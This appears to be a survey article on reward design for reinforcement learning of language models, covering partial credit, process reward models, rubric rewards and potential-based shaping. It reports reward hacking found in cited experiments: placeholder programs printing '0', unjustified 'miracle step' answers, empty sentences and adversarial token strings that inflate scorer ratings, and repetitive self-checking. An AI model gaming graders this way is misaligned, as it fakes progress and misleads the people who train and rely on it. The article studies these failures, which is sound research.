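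The clearest success comes from the competition problem whose answer is 117. Clay and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 10.2% with a strict reward and 92.2% with partial credit.

The partial credit depended on which of five milestones a rollout reached, as judged by a second language model with 32 billion parameters.

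| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sets up a method that can work, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Derives the correct relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Notices that (0, 0) appears twice and subtracts it | 0.25 |

Rollouts that answered 117 received the usual 1 instead of this score, and those that answered 118 received the usual 0.6. Rollouts that went in circles without reaching 117 lost 0.3, and those without a final answer in the required box lost 0.5, though no reward fell below zero.

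The override gave 118 a reward of 0.6, though the four milestones normally reached before that answer add up to only 0.35. This narrowed the gap in reward between 118 and 117 from 0.65 to 0.4, but the model still moved from 118 to 117.

This was close to an ideal case for partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, using a grader built around that problem's solution and its most tempting mistake. Few trainers could build such graders for thousands of problems. Training with the strict reward may also have needed more time. At a success rate of 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, so the model had something to learn from.

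Clay and colleagues also trained two altered versions of the model. They first taught one version the correct solution, which raised its starting success rate to 26.6%, and training with either kind of reward then raised it to about 86%. They trained the other version away from the correct solution until it never answered 117. It then gave no correct answers in 128 attempts under either reward, but partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6.

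Clay and colleagues don't report this suppressed model's answers, so it may not have settled on 118. The five milestones also add up to 0.6, so a model trained to avoid the correct solution might do all the reasoning, subtract the double count, and then write some other number. Either way, it would be on a plateau, with every rollout earning 0.6 and none ending in 117 to break the tie.

### Copying a sentence

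In a simpler task, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing a specific 68-character movie quote. The strict reward required the exact quote. The partial credit used edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. To score a rollout, they divided its edit distance from the quote by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1.

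| Model | Wrote the quote before training | After strict reward | After edit-distance credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made little difference to the model that already wrote the quote fairly often, for which the strict reward took effect after only about 40 training steps. It helped the two models that wrote the quote occasionally, but did nothing for the model that never wrote it, even though edit distance gives some credit to almost any English sentence. It probably failed there because sharing more letters with the quote doesn't bring a sentence much closer to being the quote.

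Clay and colleagues found that partial credit helped when the starting model produced the target behavior 0.3% to 4% of the time, and failed in every case where that rate was zero. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors the starting model almost never produces.

Edit-distance credit did worse than the strict reward when the model could already write the quote some of the time. Clay and colleagues first taught Qwen3-1.7B the quote, so that it wrote it 14% of the time, and the strict reward then raised this to 98.7%. They suspect that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the quote exactly right. For example, their version spells "youre" without an apostrophe, so a model that adds the apostrophe makes one error in 69 characters and still earns 0.986.

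If six of eight rollouts make this slip, one is exact, and one earns 0.5, GRPO gives the exact quote an advantage of 0.45 and each slip an advantage of 0.36. The update then reinforces each of the six slips almost as strongly as the one exact quote. However, the larger models that had practiced the quote learned it almost perfectly with either reward.

### Credit for results along the way

A more general method needs only one reference solution per problem. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reference solution into "reasoning points", intermediate results that later steps can use without deriving them again. The method cuts each rollout into segments, and a judge counts how many points the rollout has reached by the end of each one. Each segment gets credit for the points it adds, so different parts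 of a rollout can receive different advantages.

For the competition problem, the points might be the factorization, the count of 67, the count of 51, the overlap at (0, 0), and the answer 117. A rollout that ends in 118 has reached three of the five. A rollout that reaches 117 by a completely different method gets credit for all five, because reaching the answer counts as reaching every earlier point. Without this rule, a rollout that followed the reference solution but got the wrong answer could earn more than one that got the right answer another way.

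Fu and colleagues prove that the best possible model is the same under this reward as under a strict one, as long as some model could always reach the answer.

The method should help most on long problems. If a model gets each of a problem's n parts right with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.8, this is 17% for 8 parts but only 0.5% for 24. Fu and colleagues calculate the ratio of the average update to its random variation. Their formulas imply that a strict reward needs about 35 times as many rollouts to keep this ratio the same when a problem grows from 8 parts to 24. Rewarding each rollout for the share of parts it gets right needs only three times as many, and rewarding segment by segment can need fewer still.

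The experiments used computer-generated word problems in which the answer is a chosen number of steps from the given information. Each run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens.

| Training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Strict reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, credited to the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
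| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Partial credit made little difference with 8 steps, because the model already succeeded often enough to learn from a strict reward. It made a large difference with 16 steps. With 24 steps, it helped only when each segment got its own credit.

The results on ordinary mathematics problems are less impressive. Point matching raised accuracy on the training problems from 15.6% to 25.8%, compared with 20.3% for a strict reward. The two methods were close on problems outside the training set, with point matching ahead on one competition (37.9% against 35.4%) and behind on the 2025 AIME (53.5% against 56.0%).

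Fu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. Point matching did best, ahead of a method that starts rollouts partway through a reference solution. The model learned more when its rollouts were limited to 4,000 tokens than when they were limited to 8,000, even though the test allowed 16,000. With the longer limit, it learned to guess an answer early and stop. Fu and colleagues suggest that at 4,000 tokens it never solved a problem, so it could earn rewards only for intermediate results and training didn't encourage early guesses.

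### How a common near miss can outgrow a rare success

Even when the language model that maximizes a reward is the one we want, training on that reward can take a long detour. Shang and colleagues study this in the simplified model behind the spillover formula. If outputs don't resemble each other, an output's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The score can therefore grow quickly because the output is good or because it is common.

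Suppose a model produces a near miss 30% of the time and a full success 1% of the time. The trainer pays 0.5 for the near miss, 1 for the success and nothing for the rest. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.16, so the scores grow at these rates:

near miss: 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102

success: 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084

The success has the larger advantage, but the near miss grows 12 times as fast.

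The success can even become rarer at first, despite earning the highest reward. An output gains probability only if its score grows faster than the probability-weighted average score. If the remaining 69% is spread over many different wrong outputs, this average grows at about 0.031, mostly because of the near miss, and the success's score grows more slowly than that.

In this example, the near miss earns an above-average reward as long as outright failures are more common than full successes. Updates start to make the near miss less likely only after that, when the model may already produce it almost every time. Once only the near miss and the success remain, the time it takes for the success to become dominant is roughly inversely proportional to its probability at that point. If that probability has fallen from 1% to 0.1% during training, this takes about ten times as long.

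### What the theorem proves

Shang and colleagues prove that such a detour can be arbitrarily long. Their Theorem 1 compares training the same model with partial credit for the near miss and training it with the near miss treated as a failure. If the success starts with probability π, the time to nearly perfect performance is at most proportional to 1/π without partial credit and at least proportional to 1/π^(14/13) with it. The difference grows without limit as π approaches zero.

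The exponents are close, however. If success starts out 1,000 times rarer, the guaranteed minimum time with partial credit grows by a factor of about 1,700, while the maximum time without it grows by a factor of 1,000.

The theorem assumes one best output, one near miss, and other outputs that are all equally bad, with no output resembling another. It also assumes that the near miss starts with an above-average reward and is far more common than the success. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the near miss must start with a probability of about 95%, and the success with a probability below about 8 in a million. The example with 30% and 1% illustrates the growth rates but lies well outside these conditions.

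A more important assumption in practice is that the theorem uses the exact average update, to which every possible output contributes, however rare. Real training uses only the rollouts the model samples. At a success rate of 8 in a million, about one in 16,000 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, so a strict reward would almost never have anything to reinforce. Real training with a strict reward would therefore probably stall too under the theorem's conditions.

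The detour also occurs with less extreme numbers. Shang and colleagues simulated a near miss with a starting probability of 50% and a success with a starting probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. The reward was 0.8 for the near miss, 1 for the success and −1 for everything else. The near miss gained most of the probability before the success overtook it, and the delay was longer when the success started out rarer. The same thing happened when they estimated the update from sampled outputs instead of computing it exactly.

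### When the near miss resembles the success

So far, we have treated the near miss and the success as unrelated. But the answers 117 and 118 share a factorization and two counts, so an update that favors one should also help the other. The spillover formula represents this as an overlap between their features.

The table shows the initial growth of the success's score in the example with 30% and 1%, for three degrees of overlap. These values hold if the other outputs resemble neither of them.

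| Overlap with the near miss | Near miss earns 0.5 | Near miss earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.043 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.008 |

When the near miss and the success have an overlap of 0.5, partial credit makes the success's score grow seven times as fast as a strict reward does. Most of that growth comes from rewarding the near miss, which the model samples often. When the overlap is negative, whatever favors one output works against the other, so partial credit lowers the success's score.

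Shang and colleagues prove that a negative overlap between the features of the near miss and those of the success lengthens the delay, and that in some cases the model never gets past the near miss. They also prove that partial credit causes no such delay when the overlap is positive and large enough and the success has larger features than the near miss. If the two are similar enough, giving no credit for the near miss can prevent the model from ever reaching the success, because every penalty for the near miss also counts against the success.

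Rewarding a near miss that is similar to the success stops helping once the model's average reward rises above the near miss's reward. After that, updates from the near miss make it less likely, and they also make the success less likely because the two overlap. The success then has to become more likely through its own rewards.

### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They added two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B under two reward schemes. The first gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, while the second gave 1 if the response followed both and 0 otherwise.

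One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The first instruction is much easier, and with partial credit the model learned only that one. With a strict reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. The model started out about equally good at both and learned both with either reward. Llama and OLMo models showed the same contrast with other pairs.

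The better reward for the uneven pair depends on how many runs the trainer can do. Partial credit gave a mediocre result, while the strict reward had about equal odds of full success and complete failure. Three strict runs would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one model that follows both instructions.

A rough calculation shows how partial credit can make near misses outweigh a rare success. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 rollouts per prompt from this model. Suppose one rollout follows both instructions, 47 follow only the easy one, and 48 follow neither. With a strict reward, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 9.7. With partial credit, the success gets only 2.9, while the 47 near misses get 0.9 each, or 44 in total.

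But once every rollout follows the easy instruction, the two rewards produce the same advantages. A single success among 95 near misses again gets an advantage of 9.7, whether the near misses earn 0.5 or 0. So the stall can last only if successes have become too rare to appear, or too different from what the model now writes.

Pairing an easy instruction with a hard one doesn't always cause a stall. Qwen3-1.7B also started out much better at one instruction than the other in two other pairs, one of which again asked for a response that started with a verb, this time along with counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. With partial credit, the model learned both instructions in each pair. With the strict reward, it learned both in one pair and neither in the other. Because Shang and colleagues chose pairs to illustrate each kind of result, their experiments don't show how common stalls are.

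### Programs that print "0"

Partial credit can also fail because the model finds an easy way to earn it. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve competition problems in less common programming languages. Normally, a program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. In a side experiment with Lua, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output.

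Partial credit for programs that run seems reasonable when a model barely knows a language, since a program has to run before it can be correct. But the model's reward for running programs rose faster than its reward for correct ones. It often said it was writing a "draft" and then produced a program that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0".

Simple arithmetic explains the appeal. A program that prints "0" earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability p, crashes with probability q, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong output. On average it earns

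p + 0.2(1 − p − q),

which is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than q/4. A model whose programs crash more than four times as often as they succeed earns more by giving up. If it solves 10% of the problems and crashes on half of them, an honest attempt earns 0.18.

This is reward hacking, and the program is barely even a near miss, because it contains no part of a solution.

The two models trained with the extra credit solved 13.3% and 15.6% of 105 held-out problems from the same source, compared with 24.8% for the model trained with the strict reward. The difference was less clear on a separate benchmark, where the extra-credit models scored 18.6% and 20.2% and three models trained with the strict reward scored between 19.9% and 23.0%. The untrained model scored 11%, so the models learned a good deal of Lua even with the flawed reward.

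The strict reward worked even where successes were rare. On the Fortran version of the training problems, the starting model wrote a correct program in only 0.09% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, about 3% of groups of 32 rollouts would contain a success. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but then the model improved. Over the whole run, it wrote about 70 times as many correct programs as the starting model did in the same number of attempts.

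That starting rate is far lower than the 3.9% from which Clay and colleagues' model made little progress with a strict reward. One possible reason is that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained on more than 5,000 problems rather than on a single one. The model can solve some of the easier problems early, and the Fortran it learns from them carries over to the harder ones.

### Paying for the share of tests passed

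A common way to give programs partial credit is to reward them for the share of tests they pass. Whether this rewards progress depends on what the tests have in common.

One of the simpler problems in *Agnostics* is to write a program that reads a whole number and prints "True" if it is not prime and "False" if it is. Of the 99 numbers from 2 to 100, 74 are not prime. If the tests used each of these numbers once, a program that always printed "True" would pass about 75% of them without doing any arithmetic. A program that tried to check whether the number was prime but had a small bug might pass fewer. Because the tests all check the same ability on different inputs, a high pass rate can be very weak evidence of that ability.

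Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the prompt. Models were likely to write the expected answers directly into their programs.

The share of tests passed is more informative when each test covers a separate piece of work. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, the model had to solve several independent puzzles by combining four numbers to reach a target value in each. Passing half of the checks meant solving half of the puzzles, which no fixed answer could do. Rewarding the share solved trained the model faster than a strict reward did, by a margin that grew with the number of puzzles. *T1* also rewarded terminal agents for the number of checks passed, and their long tasks may divide up in a similar way.

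### What separates the cases

The effect of partial credit depends first on how often the model succeeds and how often it nearly succeeds before training. If it already succeeds fairly often, partial credit adds little, as with the 8-step word problems. If successes are rare and near misses are common, partial credit can help most but is also most likely to stall learning. A near miss that is as rare as the success poses little danger, because an output's influence on the update is proportional to its probability. Trainers can estimate both rates by sampling from the model before they choose a reward.

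It also matters whether the near miss lies on the way to success. Fu and colleagues test this by giving the model the first part of a reference solution and measuring how often it goes on to finish the problem. If credit tracks real progress, it should rise with this success rate. They used the test to choose instructions for their judge. The chosen instructions gave a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rate, compared with 0.77 for a standard grading rubric.

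Trainers could apply the same idea to any near miss by letting the model continue from it or revise it. A model that has the counts 67 and 51 is one subtraction away from 117, while a model that has written a program to print "0" still has to solve the whole problem.

The last condition is the difference in reward between a near miss and a success. In the example where near misses make up 30% of rollouts and successes 1%, with no overlap, the near miss grows faster than the success whenever its credit is above about 0.06. Below about 0.014, it receives less than the average reward and shrinks. A safe credit is therefore much smaller than the 0.5 or 0.6 used in these experiments. Under GRPO, even a small credit gives no protection in groups where no rollout does better than the near miss, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

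A smaller credit also gives the model less reason to game it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave 0.2 to a program that merely ran. If they had given 0.05, printing "0" would have earned more on average than an honest attempt only for a model whose programs crashed more than 19 times as often as they succeeded. A correct program already earned 0.8 more than one that merely ran in their experiment, but that doesn't help much when the model can rarely write a correct program.

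## Do rewards for reasoning steps prevent bad habits or create them?

Partial credit for outcomes depends only on what a rollout produces. A process reward also depends on the steps that led to it, so it can favor sound reasoning over a lucky answer, but it gives the model new ways to earn reward without solving the problem. Experiments have found both effects.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

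A strict reward can reinforce mistakes that cancel each other out, a weakness that process rewards are meant to fix. Suppose a model working on the competition problem finds 67 pairs for the first factor, miscounts the second as 50 instead of 51, and forgets that (0, 0) appears in both. It adds 67 and 50 and answers 117, which is correct. The strict reward gives this rollout full reward, and the update reinforces both mistakes. A rollout that counts both factors correctly but forgets the overlap answers 118 and gets no reward.

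Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a reward for the final answer alone reinforces wrong steps and penalizes correct ones. They had another language model judge each step in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were correct. These misplaced rewards and penalties partly cancel out, because good steps also appear in successful solutions, but they add a lot of noise.

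Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the flaws in unsound solutions that reach the right answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a strict reward, and four annotators helped sort the flaws in its solutions into six types. Some were fairly harmless, such as an error that didn't affect the answer. In the most striking type, the "miracle step", the derivation fails but the correct result appears anyway, without justification. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, suddenly proposed the correct pair, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution.

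To find out where miracle steps come from, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The model may therefore have had access to many of these answers before writing a derivation, perhaps because it had memorized them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that Qwen models were trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

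A miracle step combines two kinds of bad habit. Jumping to a remembered answer causes the reward, so it is a form of reward hacking if the trainer wanted a derivation. The confused steps before the jump may contribute nothing and persist only because they accompany a rewarded answer.

Larger models also produced unsound solutions. Yuan and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model's right answers had all come from unsound reasoning, and tested four leading 2025 models on them. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because of how they chose the problems.

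### Grading the whole solution

Yuan and colleagues then replaced the strict reward with a score for the reasoning. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of things a sound solution must do, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero. A smaller model, trained to imitate Gemini's scores, graded each solution against the rubric from 0 to 10. This score depends on the steps, but each rollout still gets only one reward.

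| Result | Strict reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME problems solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking their conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. Longer solutions were not more likely to be sound, so length alone doesn't explain the model's rewards.

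Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged which solutions were sound in the final test, so a model trained this way might learn to meet Gemini's standards in particular. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the grader gave its top score of 10 were unsound, so a model could still earn full reward for bad reasoning.

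### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

Reasoning can look sound and still have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by interrupting models. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to answer after the first k tokens of a reasoning trace that is T tokens long. The causal importance of the reasoning is

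(1/T) × Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is already certain of 117 before it starts reasoning, the causal importance is zero. If the probability of 117 stays at 10% for the first four fifths of the trace and then jumps to 95%, the causal importance is about 0.5, measured in bits.

Their second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. After the answer is removed from the reasoning trace, a second language model reads the trace once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

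Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises, rewarding only the outcome. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better than the one trained to reason. On tasks where at least one measure ended up high, the model trained to reason did 18 points better.

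In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called Futoshiki kept the required format but stopped writing out its reasoning. Its reasoning trace was just the words "reasoning process here", which was placeholder text from the prompt showing the model where to put its reasoning.

Outcome rewards don't always make reasoning decay. On hard competition mathematics, they raised the reasoning's causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Reasoning seems to decay mainly on tasks that the model can learn to do without it.

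Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to show the model well-reasoned solutions before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 512 such solutions raised causal importance to about 0.4 by the end of training, compared with 0.05 without them. Sufficiency reached about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1.

The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Adding either one generally raised both measures compared with using the outcome reward alone, and final accuracy was about the same. Yu and colleagues worried that the model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but they still found an improvement after removing restatements of the question.

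A model could also exploit a reward for causal importance. The score is highest when the answer stays uncertain until late in the trace, so the model could raise its score by delaying the decisive step, without reasoning any better.

### Models that learn to sound right

Researchers have compared rewards for steps with rewards for outcomes since at least 2022, when Uesato and colleagues did so on math word problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used human judgments of whether each step was correct. A model trained on such judgments to score new steps is called a process reward model.

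Process reward models first proved useful for choosing the best of several finished solutions. Using one to train a language model is riskier, because the language model learns to produce more of any kind of text that the process reward model scores too highly.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the scores of a process reward model. With one scorer, Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 4%. With another, made by the developers of Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes for the scorer to penalize.

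The model trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of their reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another language model rephrase them without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained model's scored 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472, so by this measure wording accounts for 43% of the gain. The rest may not have come from better mathematics, since training barely improved the model's accuracy.

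Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that would raise the score of any flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems they hadn't used in the search. The same method raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it failed with the Qwen scorer. But the Qwen scorer gave full marks to the empty sentence, so a scorer may still be unsafe to train against even if one kind of manipulation fails on it.

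This was a severe test, because a small model was working on problems it could hardly ever solve and nothing checked its answers. A habit that exploits a grader's errors has the greatest advantage when real attempts to solve the problem mostly fail. A stronger model on easier problems would have produced sound reasoning more often, so the grader would have had more of it to reward.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

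A trainer who scores each step must also decide how to combine the scores. The usual method credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding scores this way causes much of the trouble. They propose crediting a step with the lowest score from that step onward instead, and giving no credit to steps after the worst one.

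Here is how the two methods would treat a rollout on the competition problem, with made-up scores and no discount for later steps.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Plans to factor | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Plans to count each case | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Factors and counts 67 and 51 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Adds them without subtracting the overlap | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
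| Answers 118 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives positive credit to the planning and negative credit to the factorization, which is the useful part of the rollout. The model can raise its total from 1.9 to 2.7 by adding another planning step worth 0.8. A concise correct solution with three steps worth 0.5 each would total 1.5, less than the wrong solution. Taking the minimum step reward gives the correct solution 0.5 and the wrong one −0.6, and extra planning doesn't help.

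When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with summed step scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. The model learned to plan without solving the problem. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When they used the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the model scored 49.3%. A model trained with a strict reward scored 48.3%, and the process reward reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps.

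Using the lowest step score as the reward has the opposite weakness, because every extra step is another chance to lose reward. If each step of an honest solution has a 10% chance of getting a low score, a ten-step solution has only about a 35% chance of avoiding low scores altogether, while a single harmless sentence nearly always avoids one. The Qwen scorer in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment also used the lowest step score, which helps explain why the model stopped attempting the problems.

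Cheng and colleagues eventually had the same problem. After about 270 training steps, their model began to write things like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Their process reward model scored each reasoning step without access to what came next, so it couldn't account for the missing solution. In another version, which gave less credit to responses with more steps, the model put everything into one very long step.

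When Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, the model no longer ended up giving empty responses, and its average score rose to 53.3%. This suggests that process rewards work better as a supplement to outcome rewards than as a replacement for them.

Even the combination failed in a run that trained a different model and doubled the weight of the process reward. At step 361, a few long, highly repetitive responses began to receive credit for correct answers. By step 365, training had collapsed. The repetition did not help solve the problems, but it spread because neither reward penalized it.

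### Loops and repeated checks

A trainer can try to prevent padding by penalizing it. Clay and colleagues, who used partial credit to teach a model a single competition problem, say that models often "farm" such credit by repeating early steps. Their grader therefore subtracted 0.3 for going in circles.

Clay and colleagues' scoring already limited the problem because it counted each milestone only once. A rollout that factored the equation five times scored no higher than one that factored it once. With the penalty, looping also lowered the score. The first three milestones were worth 0.2 in total, so a rollout that reached only those and then looped scored zero. They did not test the penalty separately, so it is unclear how much it contributed to their result.

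More general rubrics can unintentionally reward repetition, such as by giving a bonus for checking a result. Xie and colleagues studied an existing method that combines rubric scores into one reward for the whole response. On the 2025 AIME, the method raised the average number of self-correction phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4. Responses that got stuck in loops were correct 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the rest.

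Xie and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model keeps rechecking its work to raise its rubric score. That may explain the new phrases, but looping was already common before training. By their definition, which also counts repeated headings and paragraphs, 56.8% of the untrained model's responses looped, compared with 48.1% after training. Training seems to have replaced one kind of repetition with another.

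Their own method assigns each rubric item to a particular step and compares that step's score with the corresponding step in other rollouts of the same prompt. The result affects only the tokens in that step. If every rollout earns the same credit for its opening step, that credit has no effect. The method reduced looping to 26.5% of responses and self-correction phrases to 14.8 per response, which is still far more than before training.

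Training without the comparison between rollouts lowered the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 72.5% to 56.8%, and the model learned to write its solutions as a single step.

### Credit that must be paid back

The problem of farming credit is older than language models. In an experiment from the 1990s, researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned credit on the part of each circle that brought it closer.

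Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add intermediate rewards without creating such loopholes. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Moving from one state to the next earns an extra reward of

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

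Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This sum telescopes because every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once. If the trainer sets the potential of every finished rollout to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on the prompt, so the model can't change it, and whichever behavior earned the most reward before still earns the most.

If the potential were based on distance to the goal and there were no discounting, the agent on the bicycle would lose as much credit riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it, so a full circle would earn no net credit.

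In the competition problem, a trainer might raise the potential by 0.2 for each of three results: the factorization, the count of 67 and the count of 51. A rollout that reaches all three gains 0.6 along the way. When it gives its final answer, the potential drops to zero and it loses the 0.6. Its total reward is therefore 1 if it gives the correct answer, 117, and 0 if it answers 118, the same as under a strict reward.

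Fu and colleagues use similar differences to reward intermediate results but, as they point out, their method lets unsuccessful rollouts keep the credit. This leaves the best possible model unchanged, but it can change the ranking of imperfect ones. Suppose one model always answers 118 and keeps 0.6 in credit, while another gives the correct answer, 117, half of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The first averages 0.6 and the second 0.5. Under a strict reward or potential-based shaping, the first would average 0 and the second would still average 0.5.

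Letting the model keep the credit can therefore cause a plateau, but it also allows the model to learn from failed attempts. If the trainer takes back the credit by the end of every rollout and rewards the rollout as a whole, the extra reward is the same for all rollouts of a prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so the extra reward has no effect.

Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this problem, even if the trainer credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. Without discounting, the extra rewards from a given step onward add up to −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't depend on what the model writes next, so the average update stays the same, although it may become less noisy. For the model to learn more from failures, the trainer would have to give extra weight to rewards that come soon after a step, before later shaping rewards cancel them out, and the theorem doesn't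 cover that weighting.

It also doesn't guarantee faster learning, because it covers how much reward different behaviors earn but not how long a model takes to learn them. For example, if the potential is high for a dead end, a learner that responds mainly to immediate rewards may keep going there for a long time.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

A natural choice for the potential is the model's chance of solving the problem from its current position. The extra reward for a step is then the change in that chance. Setlur and colleagues (2024) propose this kind of credit in *Rewarding Progress*, arguing that a step should earn reward for making success more likely, which is not the same as being correct.

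A progress reward scores each step by how much it changes the model's chance of solving the problem. If a model with a 4% chance of solving the competition problem restates the equation, the step is correct but earns nothing because the chance stays at 4%. If factoring the equation then raises the chance to 30%, that step earns 0.26. If a counting mistake then lowers the chance to 5%, that step loses 0.25. A process reward model that only checks for mistakes might score the restatement as highly as the factorization. It might also give the maximum score to a promise to solve the problem step by step, which would earn little or nothing for progress.

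The chance of success is hard to measure. One method is to let the model finish the problem many times from each step and count how often it succeeds. With 16 attempts and a true chance of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 12 percentage points. If the next step raises the true chance to 60%, its estimate will still be lower than the previous one nearly a quarter of the time, making the step look harmful. More attempts would reduce the noise, but the trainer needs them for every step of every rollout.

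GRPO-VPS, a method that needs fewer resources, measures how much probability the model gives to the known correct answer after each step. Xie and colleagues compared it with other rewards and with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, on six mathematics tests.

| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 58.5% | 61.7% |
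| Progress toward the answer (GRPO-VPS) | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Correct answers only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |
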